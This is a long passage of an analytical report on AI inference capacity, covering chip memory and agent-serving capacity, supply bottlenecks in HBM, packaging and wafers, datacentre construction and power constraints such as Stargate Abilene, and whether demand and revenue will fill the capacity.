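Kimi K2.6's weights take up 0.5 terabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight H200s has 1.13 terabytes of HBM, so after loading the weights it has about 79 gigabytes per chip left for caches. A rack with 72 GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and also needs just one copy of the weights, which leaves 281 gigabytes per chip. A GB300 has twice as much memory as an H200 but can hold 3.6 times as much cache, partly because the rack spreads the weights over more chips.

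The gap would widen if the H200 server, which lacks fast 4-bit arithmetic, stored the weights at one byte each. The weights would then take up a terabyte and leave only 16 gigabytes per chip for cache, so a GB300 could hold about 18 times as much. This is only an illustration, and Epoch AI's index models more than cache space, but its eightfold difference lies between the two results.

H100-equivalents also don't capture all of the improvement. The GB200 and GB300 have the same peak 8-bit speed in Epoch AI's database, so each counts as about 2.5 H100s. However, SemiAnalysis found that a GB300 rack achieved up to 2.83 times the throughput of a GB200 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and attributes this to the GB300 having 50% more HBM. The typical gain is presumably smaller. The test requests had 8,000 input tokens, so extra memory can help even when contexts are fairly short.

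### Why the 4.6-fold rate probably won't continue

Epoch AI expects growth in serving capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the stock grew 4.6-fold. As with computing power, the stock's growth rate should move towards that of sales, so 3.3-fold is a better starting point for a projection than 4.6-fold.

Much of last year's gain also came from replacing older chips with newer ones. By mid-2026, most of the world's capacity on the index came from chips that were new or not yet on sale at the start of 2025. B300 and GB300 chips provided about 47%, B200s and GB200s another 26%, and Google's TPU v7 about 14%. Epoch AI estimates that the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200, will raise capacity per chip only 2.2-fold.

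That gain may be smaller than the increase in arithmetic speed. Rubin will perform 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. A GB300 performs about 15 quadrillion, so Rubin would be more than three times as fast if Nvidia measures both the same way. If the gain is smaller than that, a forecast based on computing power would overstate the growth in agents from Blackwell to Rubin, although it understated the growth from Hopper to Blackwell.

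The GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput on Kimi K3, which could also affect the growth rate. If every chip fell short by half, growth would still be 4.6-fold. But software for newer chips tends to be less mature, and if only the B300 and GB300 fell short, growth over the year would be between 3.5-fold and 4-fold.

Nvidia itself reports much larger gains. According to Wccftech, the company's results show that a GB300 can serve 57.5 concurrent agents, 41 times as many as the 1.4 an H200 can serve. Nvidia also claims that, per megawatt, a GB300 rack can produce up to 80 times as much as an H200 server on Kimi K3, and a Vera Rubin rack up to 30 times as much as a GB300 rack on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

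These ratios are consistent with Epoch AI's because they compare hardware under conditions that the older chips handle badly. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which is too much for an eight-chip H200 server, so the operator has to split the model across servers with slower links between them. The Rubin comparison is for 160 tokens a second per user, a speed at which a GB300 is probably near its limit and can serve few users at once. Rubin's advantage should be smaller at slower speeds. A forecast that applied the 30-fold figure to every instance would be far too high.

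The right growth rate depends on the kind of instance being counted. For short requests, which are limited by arithmetic, the 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power is reasonable. For agents with long cached contexts, serving capacity is the better measure, and annual sales measured this way have recently grown 3.3-fold a year. Over two years, the first rate would multiply sales by about 6 and the second by about 11, though the second is likely to slow.

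### What limits production

Neither trend can continue unless manufacturers can make enough chips. An AI chip needs processor dies cut from silicon wafers, stacks of HBM, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies these as the three main bottlenecks and finds that all have been in tight supply since 2023. The one that limits production most has changed over time.

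The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all AI processor dies on its most advanced production lines, which also serve customers outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025, but more than 90% of the HBM and of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by outbidding other buyers, such as phone makers, but they can't get much more HBM or packaging this way because they already buy almost all of it.

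AI chips have limited room to take a larger share of wafer output. If they needed twice as many wafers each year and total output stayed the same, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 96% in 2028. Output will presumably grow, and newer chips may provide more computing power per wafer, so the limit should arrive later than that.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The packaging method, CoWoS, places the processor and the HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon with dense wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them, so finished dies and memory are of little use without CoWoS. The shortage seems to have eased. Epoch AI found that packaging's share of spending on chip components fell from 19% in early 2024 to 15% in late 2025, though a lower share doesn't prove that supply was plentiful.

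Memory's share rose over the same period, from 52% to 63%. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that the four designers spent about $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. Spending rose partly because each chip now has more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a GB300 has 288, or about 115 per H100-equivalent. Higher spending alone therefore doesn't show that HBM is scarce.

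Li and Bye nevertheless treat HBM as the bottleneck for chips shipped through 2027. This is plausible because AI chips already use nearly all the HBM, so their makers can get more only if memory companies expand production. Chipmakers could still raise the number of H100-equivalents by building chips with more computing power per gigabyte of memory, but this would do much less for agents with long contexts because it would add no room for their caches.

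Lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, are a limit further back in the supply chain. The most advanced chips require machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them. The number of these machines limits how many advanced wafers the world can produce. As long as AI chips need only a modest share of those wafers, a shortage of machines would raise prices before it stopped AI chip production from growing. If that share keeps rising, the supply of machines could become the main constraint later in the decade.

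Some analysts think overall chip production is now limiting the expansion of AI computing. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls production a "binding constraint". It argues that demand has exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts and that supply can't catch up quickly because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Shortages in 2026 therefore result partly from decisions manufacturers made before they knew how high demand would be.

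Spending on chip supply can grow well before the number of chips does. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, estimated that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is around $600 billion and that spending across the whole supply chain is about a trillion. Some of this money pays for chips and other equipment that will start running the same year, but much of the rest goes toward preparing for later years.

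## How datacentre construction and power turn chips into running instances

Chips can run instances only once they are in a building with electricity and cooling. By the end of 2025 companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents, but probably only 12 to 16 million were operating. Each gigawatt of server power can run from 2 million to 80 million instances of Kimi K2.6, depending on request length. The main dispute is whether the United States, where most AI datacentres are, can supply enough power.

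### From bare land to a working datacentre

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of power. Delivering a datacentre can take more than four years from the land purchase, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). Construction is usually the shorter part of that time. Epoch AI found that large AI sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation (GlobeSt, *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers*, 2026).

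Datacentres mainly get power from the grid or from generators on site. For a grid connection, the grid operator first simulates how the new site would affect the network at peak demand, and the utility may then have to build lines or substations. Generating power on site, which the industry calls "behind the meter", avoids the wait for the grid, but the developer needs generators, a gas supply and an air-pollution permit. The permit alone can take a year or more even in the fastest states, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026).

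Once the building has a roof, workers install cooling and electrical equipment, then racks and network cables. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this by default, and longer if satellite images show the cooling or power equipment is missing. Inexperienced developers often underestimate this stage. The builder of a New Jersey datacentre for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers were late and the chillers took months to install. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that delivery took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

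Stargate Abilene in Texas is one of the best-documented large sites. The datacentre developer Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reconstructs the site's progress from satellite and drone images, permits and company statements. Land clearing for the first buildings began around the end of May 2024, and the first racks arrived in June 2025. The first of eight buildings was fully running by late September, 16 months after clearing began.

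| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
| September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw, without cooling and electrical losses. Oracle confirmed the six buildings in September, but the last row is an estimate. In March, building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had seven months before it opened, so Epoch AI estimated that building 8 would open seven months later. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that such dates can slip. In April 2026, after Oracle revealed that only 200 megawatts were running, Epoch AI moved the opening of buildings 3 and 4 almost two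 months later, and that of the last two buildings from July to November.

A finished building can also stop working. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, which tracks energy and datacentre projects, cites a report that faults in power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned expansion there, and Microsoft later took up the capacity. A cancellation like this changes whose instances will run at a site, but not necessarily how many.

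### The lag between sale and operation

Developers order chips long before a building is ready, so the chips sit unused for much less time than the building takes to construct. To estimate how many chips were running at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts those sold one or two quarters earlier. A one-quarter lag gives about 16 million H100-equivalents and a two-quarter lag about 12 million.

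There is little evidence on how long the lag is. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it said "within weeks". Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, says in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that other clouds still take six months. He adds that about 15% of newly installed Blackwell chips need attention, which can mean plugging them in again or sending them back. Nvidia may also record a sale when it delivers to a server maker, before any cloud company has the chips, so the lag could be a full quarter even when installation is fast.

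If the stock grows at a steady rate, the share in operation is:

> share operating = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(lag in years)

With 2.6-fold annual growth, a one-quarter lag leaves 79% of the chips operating and a two-quarter lag leaves 62%. The loss is larger for agents because the chips not yet running are the newest, which serve the most agents. Agent-serving capacity has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate the same lags leave 68% and 47% of it operating.

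A constant lag between selling chips and running them lowers the number of instances without changing how fast it grows, but a lengthening lag also slows growth. If the lag stays at one quarter, the operating stock will grow 2.7-fold in 2026, from 16 million to the roughly 43 million sold by September. If it lengthens to two quarters, the operating stock will grow only 2.1-fold, to the 33 million or so sold by June. A shortage of buildings or electricity would probably lengthen the lag well before it affected chip sales.

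### How many instances a gigawatt can run

Epoch AI thinks Abilene's first building has about 50,000 GB200 chips and 103 megawatts of IT power. That is 2.06 kilowatts per chip, or 148 kilowatts per rack of 72. Patel estimates that a rack uses 120 to 140 kilowatts, and network and other equipment outside the rack could account for the difference. At 148 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 6,700 racks.

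A datacentre also needs power for cooling and electrical losses, on top of what its IT equipment draws. Patel adds 20 to 30% for these, while Epoch AI equates 200 megawatts of IT power at Abilene with about 300 megawatts for the whole facility. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) gives 1.2 gigawatts as the full site's expected peak draw, which also fits the higher ratio. At Abilene's ratio, each rack needs about 216 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of total site power supports only about 4,600 racks. Announcements often don't specify whether they mean IT power or total site power, and confusing the two can change an estimate by almost half.

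The table multiplies these rack counts by the number of instances per rack from Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6, at 35 tokens a second per instance. The third row uses the rough estimate for a context already in the KV cache.

| Input tokens per request | Instances per rack | Per gigawatt of IT power | Per gigawatt of site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11,900 | 80 million | 55 million |
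| 25,000 | 3,500 | 24 million | 16 million |
| 128,000, mostly cached | 800 | 5.4 million | 3.7 million |
| 128,000, processed from scratch | 290 | 2 million | 1.4 million |

If Abilene served only Kimi K2.6, its roughly 5,600 racks could run between 1.6 million and 4.4 million instances with 128,000-token requests. If most agents were waiting for tools or people, memory would be the limit. Each rack could hold about 2,900 contexts, so racks drawing a gigawatt of IT power could hold about 19 million open sessions.

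Leading closed models probably need more hardware. Epoch AI's October estimate implies one to four frontier agents per chip, so a gigawatt of IT power would run only 400,000 to 2 million agents.

### What "agents per megawatt" measures

The numbers in the table are calculated, but Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports measurements of real systems running the company's benchmark of recorded coding sessions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the benchmark sets three levels of service. At the lowest, three quarters of requests must receive at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The middle level requires 60 tokens a second and a first token within 5 seconds, and the highest requires 180 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds.

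Agents per megawatt is the largest number of agents that a system can serve at a given level, divided by the power its chips draw during the test. Operators may use the same methods as in a real service, including speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode, as long as the model's answers don't get worse.

The power figure covers only the processors and their HBM, not other server parts, networking or cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI processors use about 40% of a datacentre's power, so a score of 10,000 agents per megawatt would mean about 4,000 agents per megawatt of site power. Applying the score to a site's total power would overstate the number of agents 2.5-fold.

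Some of the measured gap between chip generations may come from software tuning. Nvidia tuned the software for its B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the older H200 and AMD's MI355X itself and says those two systems may have more room for improvement.

If a GB300 rack drew as much power as a GB200 rack, Nvidia's figure of 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 would give about 28 million agents per gigawatt of IT power. That is close to the 24 million calculated for requests of 25,000 tokens, about the average length in the benchmark. The match is partly luck, since the calculated figure is for a different model and leaves out waiting agents.

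### Whether electricity will limit growth

Patel argues that American power supply will keep up with AI because developers can afford almost any kind of generator. The most efficient gas plants cost about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity. Paying $3,500 instead would add only a few cents to the hourly cost of running a chip. If the price of electricity doubled, an H100 that costs $1.40 an hour would cost $1.50. Developers can use converted jet engines, ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries when the best turbines are sold out.

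Patel also thinks the grid has spare capacity. Utilities build enough for the hottest days of the year, and much of it is unused the rest of the time. He estimates that datacentres could use another 20% of the grid, or about 200 gigawatts, if batteries and rarely used gas plants covered the peaks in demand. He concedes that the regulation would be difficult.

Works in Progress calls the availability of electricity the "primary bottleneck", but attributes this to slow grid connections rather than a lack of energy. The median new power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, compared with less than 20 months in 2005. Datacentres wait in a separate queue with similar problems. When xAI opened its Memphis datacentre in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines.

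The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Patel also co-wrote *US Grid Constraints* (Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a SemiAnalysis forecast that the grid will run out of spare capacity by 2027. It projects that American datacentres will add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030. The grid is gaining only about 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that operators can rely on at peak times, and other customers need some of that. PJM, the largest American grid, already fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of its target when it bought capacity for 2027–28.

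The important question is then how quickly on-site generation can fill the gap. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for equipment to power AI datacentres on site, including about 20 gigawatts ordered in the second quarter of 2026. But they expect only about 3 gigawatts of servers to be running on such power by the end of the year.

The generating capacity on order is also larger than the server capacity it can supply, because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. OpenAI's Shackelford campus, also near Abilene, has more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or over 2.1 gigawatts of generation for 1.4 gigawatts of servers. A planned campus in New Mexico would have 2.45 gigawatts of generation for 1.3 gigawatts of servers. At those ratios, 75 gigawatts of equipment would support about 40 to 50 gigawatts of servers.

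SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power by 2028. In Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*, Tim Hade of the energy company Voltus rejects that timeline as a fantasy. On-site supply would have to grow 13-fold in two years if the 40 gigawatts refers to servers, or about sevenfold if it refers to generators. Doubling every year would give only a fourfold increase. Hade expects datacentres to gain more in the next few years from reducing their use when the grid is busy. Voltus sells that kind of flexibility and SemiAnalysis sells its energy forecasts, so both have a commercial interest.

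Using power flexibly would reduce the number of running instances only slightly, because a site that shut down completely for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its running time. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, many of Meta's AI datacentres already aim for only 99% uptime and have no backup generators. For comparison, Works in Progress reports that 42% of the capacity on ERCOT, the main Texas grid, went unused for half the time in 2024.

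### Turbines, permits and local opposition

Large gas turbines take three to four years to deliver, compared with about 18 months historically, and transformers take equally long. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* forecasts that the power shortage will be worst through 2028 and 2029, after which supply should begin to catch up. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that the first free delivery slots for new turbines were after 2030.

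Smaller piston engines have filled some of the gap, as Patel predicted, because utilities rarely compete for them. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. INNIO, another manufacturer, plans to increase production from 3.5 gigawatts of engines a year in 2025 to about 10 by 2030. The number of companies with large orders for off-grid datacentres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. This is good evidence that a turbine shortage alone won't stop construction.

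A site that has generators may still be unable to run them. At the New Mexico campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, the developer split the generators into two groups, each just below the federal limit of 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Plants above that limit face a much longer review. One group could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides, but the developer promised to keep it to 248.9. The state regulator decided it couldn't enforce limits so close to the threshold, and the public sent in about 7,155 comments. In April 2026, the developer withdrew the plan and switched to cleaner fuel cells. The state's Supreme Court then suspended the permit process in August.

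The fuel cells also need gas from a pipeline that was due in August 2026 but did not yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues now expect gas in spring 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Three months earlier, Knuhtsen and colleagues at the same firm had expected no power before 2029, so even close observers' estimates for a single site can differ widely.

Shackelford, which has the same chip owner and user, went much faster. Cleanview dates land clearing to September 2025 and work on five buildings to April 2026. A year after the clearing began, Holbrook and colleagues described the campus as about to start operating. On-site gas power is easier to permit in Texas, and developers there can often build their own pipelines. xAI also chose its location carefully. Its Colossus 2 datacentre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the power plant is across the border in Mississippi, where turbines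 could run for up to a year without an air permit.

Connection queues are a poor measure of any shortage. By April 2026, ERCOT was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, mostly datacentres, although demand on its grid has never exceeded about 86 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the datacentre demand in the queue to be "phantom". Developers may file the same project in several places or request power before they have a customer. The operator still has to study these requests, which delays real projects.

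Local opposition limits datacentre construction less than the number of proposed bans suggests. Lawmakers in at least 12 US states had proposed freezes on new datacentres by April 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues find that the freezes mostly affect places with few serious projects. Maine nearly enacted the first statewide ban before its governor vetoed it, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts there. Opposition has also reached major projects. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes a ban on future datacentres in Lordstown, one of the seven US Stargate locations, and resistance to another site, in Michigan.

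News reports claimed in spring 2026 that half of the American datacentre capacity planned for the year faced delay or cancellation. The underlying data listed 12 gigawatts due in 2026, with only 5 under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their own forecast for the year had changed by about 1% for datacentres that cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. Their reply to the 5-gigawatt figure is persuasive because satellite images can confirm construction, though a stable forecast doesn't prove that the capacity will be delivered.

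### Comparing power with chip sales

A rough calculation suggests that new datacentres and new chips were about in balance in 2026. If sales follow their trend, the stock of chips grows by about 30 million H100-equivalents over the year. At Abilene's density of about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, those chips would need about 24 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis forecasts about 21 gigawatts of new capacity in the United States, and Patel says more than 70% of AI datacentres are there, which suggests about 30 gigawatts worldwide. Some of that capacity goes to ordinary computing, which leaves little beyond what the new chips need.

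The balance between chips and power is likely to tighten. According to Epoch AI, sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, while the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. If both trends continue, the power needed for each year's new chips will grow about 1.8-fold annually. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the power capacity American datacentres add each year will grow only fourfold between 2026 and 2030, or 1.4-fold a year. With the efficiency gains, that would allow annual additions of computing power to double each year, but not to grow 2.5-fold.

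So even a forecast from people who think on-site power will succeed implies that growth in instances will slow somewhat, unless construction speeds up in other countries or chip efficiency improves faster, both of which could happen. Electricity is more likely to slow this growth than to stop it.

A shortage of workers could slow datacentre construction further. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", and Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the US will be short of 288,000 datacentre construction workers in 2027. This shortage may also ease with time, because assembling electrical and cooling equipment in factories can cut the work on site by about 63%.

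### Gaining instances without more power

An existing site can run more instances with better software alone. Artificial Analysis saw the software settings for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release. Replacing the chips can bring a larger gain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 megawatts. That is about 2,590 per megawatt, roughly twice the figure at Abilene. If Oracle refitted Abilene with Shackelford's chips, the site would have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million, using no more electricity.

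Refitting older sites would bring larger gains. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used about 400,000 H100-equivalents on 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024, or about 670 per megawatt. Bringing that capacity up to Shackelford's level would nearly quadruple its computing power, though this overstates the gain from the new chips if OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts includes cooling. The number of agents could grow even more. A GB300 can serve about eight times as many agents as an H200 on Epoch AI's index and draws perhaps one and a half times as much power, so the same electricity would support about five times as many agents.

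The new racks need liquid cooling, which many older datacentres lack, and much more power in one place, so not every building can take them. Patel expects the power per rack to rise from 120 or 140 kilowatts today to nearly a megawatt in a coming Nvidia generation.

Replacement also makes sense only when power is scarcer than chips. Patel reports that AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, well above their running cost of $1.40, so owners have good reason to keep them. Suppose an old site runs one million agents, and its owner receives enough new chips to run five million on the same power. If a second site is ready for the new chips, the two sites can run six million agents together, and replacing the old chips would lose one million of them. If the second site is a year late, replacing the old chips lets the owner run five million agents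 that year instead of one million.

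## Whether inference demand will fill the capacity

Installed chips run instances only when someone will pay for the output. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand could already exceed capacity or might not until about 2030, depending on the length of requests and how demand is measured. Most evidence from 2026 points to a shortage of chips for leading models, but the highest demand estimate describes what people might use rather than what they pay for.

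### How soon demand could overtake supply

Epoch AI based its demand estimate on software engineers, who are among the heaviest users of AI. There are about 30 million of them, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Epoch AI assumed that all 14 million use AI as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's employees average roughly 1 million output tokens a day each. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Total demand would be about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate and 4 billion at Apple's.

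For supply, Epoch AI uses its ceilings for the GB200 and GB300 chips, which range from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second. The time until demand catches up is:

> years until shortage = ln(supply ÷ demand) ÷ ln(demand growth ÷ supply growth)

For short requests and the higher demand figure, supply is five times demand. Demand grows 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, so the ratio of supply to demand falls by a factor of about 2.9 each year, and demand catches up in about a year and a half.

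| Input tokens per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Shortage if demand is 4 billion | Shortage if demand is 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | after 18 months | after 51 months |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | after 5 months | after 38 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | already | after 10 months |

The supply figures are for the end of 2025, but the demand figures are from spring 2026. If supply grew 3.4-fold a year in between, the 18 months become about 24 and the 5 months about 10, both counted from May 2026. At 128,000 tokens, the higher demand figure would still be nearly five times supply.

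Supply also needs two corrections, which roughly cancel out. Adding the world's other AI chips would multiply it by 1.6 to 2.5. But at most about 79% of the chips sold were operating, and if half of those served users, as at OpenAI, supply would fall by 60%.

The 4 billion figure is much less certain. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every working day, the total would be about $1 trillion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) cites an Exponential View estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching only $200 billion a year. Most employers don't pay for that many tokens per engineer, though engineers might well use them if their employers did.

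The growth rate is just as important. Google's total traffic grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, and at that rate the shortage would come in 27 months instead of the 18 in the table. Its API traffic grew 3.2-fold over the three quarters to October, or about 4.7-fold a year, which would put the shortage five years away. Agent traffic on OpenRouter grew much faster, fourteenfold in six months. A shortage is therefore likely to affect agents with long contexts well before it affects people who ask a chatbot short questions.

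### Signs of a shortage in 2026

Companies were already competing for chips in early 2026. The hourly rent for an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of that year, according to Epoch AI. Rents on existing chips would normally fall as better ones arrive. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which should lower the rent on an old chip by about a third each year. The rise in rents is good evidence of scarcity, but it doesn't show whether renters wanted the chips for training or inference.

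Anthropic also rationed its service by reducing users' quotas at peak hours and encouraging them to work at quieter times. Its chief executive, Amodei, had said in December 2025 that some rivals were taking too much risk with their spending. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, taekim argues that Anthropic was the one that misjudged demand.

Anthropic's next deal supports that view. In spring 2026, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a datacentre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on computing in 2025. Anthropic would be unlikely to make this deal if it had spare chips.

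Revenue is better evidence of demand than token counts, because re-read text inflates the counts. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. That is a growth rate of 7.5-fold a year, up from 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The total is slightly overstated because Anthropic counts the full price of tokens sold through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

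The growth may not last. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again. Coding agents may have become useful enough in late 2025 to cause a one-time surge (You and Bye). OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern after ChatGPT's launch, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024.

Token prices also give some reason to doubt that capacity is scarce. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. A seller that can't meet demand has little reason to hold prices down. But a more efficient model can make a lower price profitable, and a company that fears losing customers may prefer quotas to higher prices. The rise in rents is stronger evidence, since rents are what companies themselves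 pay for capacity.

### The case that companies are building too much

One argument for a glut is that chips appear to be mostly idle. Worldwide token traffic in early 2026 implied roughly 40 to 560 million output tokens a second, depending on the ratio of input to output. At the same ratios, the maximum output in Epoch AI's supply model is 13 to 36 times higher. If these figures are taken literally, the Blackwell chips alone could have handled all the traffic at 3 to 8% of their capacity.

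That is hard to reconcile with rising rents. More likely, the ceilings, which assume an open model and no training, are too high. Operators also need spare capacity for busy hours. A large gap between calculated capacity and measured use is therefore weak evidence of overbuilding.

The gap between spending and revenue is more worrying for investors. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, about five times the market's revenue. If the equipment lasts five years, each year's purchases cost about $200 billion a year to replace, which would use up all of today's revenue before electricity, staff or interest. Some of the equipment supports other businesses, such as advertising, so the comparison slightly overstates the gap. But the spending still depends on revenue growing several times over.

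Customers may not keep increasing their budgets if they gain little from AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%, although many more large firms were using agents widely. The tools may still be useful, since a team can save many hours without visibly changing the whole company's profits, and firms may take time to reorganise around them. Customers were also still buying more, according to the August revenue figures. But if profits stay flat for another few years, finance departments will have a good reason to cut back.

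A glut of capacity would probably lower prices before it reduced the number of running instances. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt datacentre costs $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year to operate. It would hold roughly 330,000 to 480,000 GB200 chips, depending on how much power goes to cooling. Spread over five years, the upfront cost is about $1.80 to $2.60 per chip per hour, while operation costs only 20 to 30 cents. An owner who can charge only $1 an hour loses money but would lose more by switching the chips off.

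A financial crash in AI wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of instances in the short run. Lower prices could even increase it by making low-value tasks worth running. The crash would limit the number later, when companies stopped ordering new chips.

### Whether cheaper inference raises total use

More efficient models could create a glut by doing the same work with fewer chips. In their September 2026 report *The plunging price of thought*, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of AI was falling 13-fold a year. They recorded the cheapest model able to reach each score on five tests and counted every token it used, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains. For example, OpenAI's o3 spent about $0.30 per question to score 75%, adjusted for guessing, on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004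 per question, about 725 times less.

The rate is an average of rates that differ widely. Costs fell by 39 to 43% a quarter on tests of game skill and by 50 to 52% on mathematics. They fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year). Two years later, the decline slows to 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year).

One possible reason is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though Emberson and Roodman did not test this. Production costs may therefore fall more slowly than prices, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Developers may also train their models for particular tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs fell faster on tests without random elements, which are easier to train for.

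Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. The price per token for a given level of ability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10 to 59%). Zhu combined benchmark scores into one scale of ability and estimated how list prices vary along it. The estimate covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Epoch AI follows only the cheapest model at each level.

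Zhu's price index also fell in steps, mostly when new models appeared. Developers tend to offer a better model at a similar price rather than the same model for less, and the average list price rose slightly. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. That fits with the chip shortage in those months, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate decline.

Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task. This does not contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, which Zhu says the data cannot be used to test. The token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, and they came from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, gives a rate in between, with the price of a fixed benchmark score falling 5- to 10-fold a year.

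The choice between these rates matters surprisingly little for whether chips stay busy. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7-fold in 2025. If the price of a unit of AI work fell 13-fold, customers bought about 61 times as much work. If it fell by 40%, they bought about 8 times as much. But if the price fell because each unit needed less hardware, the faster fall also means less hardware per unit, and the two effects cancel:

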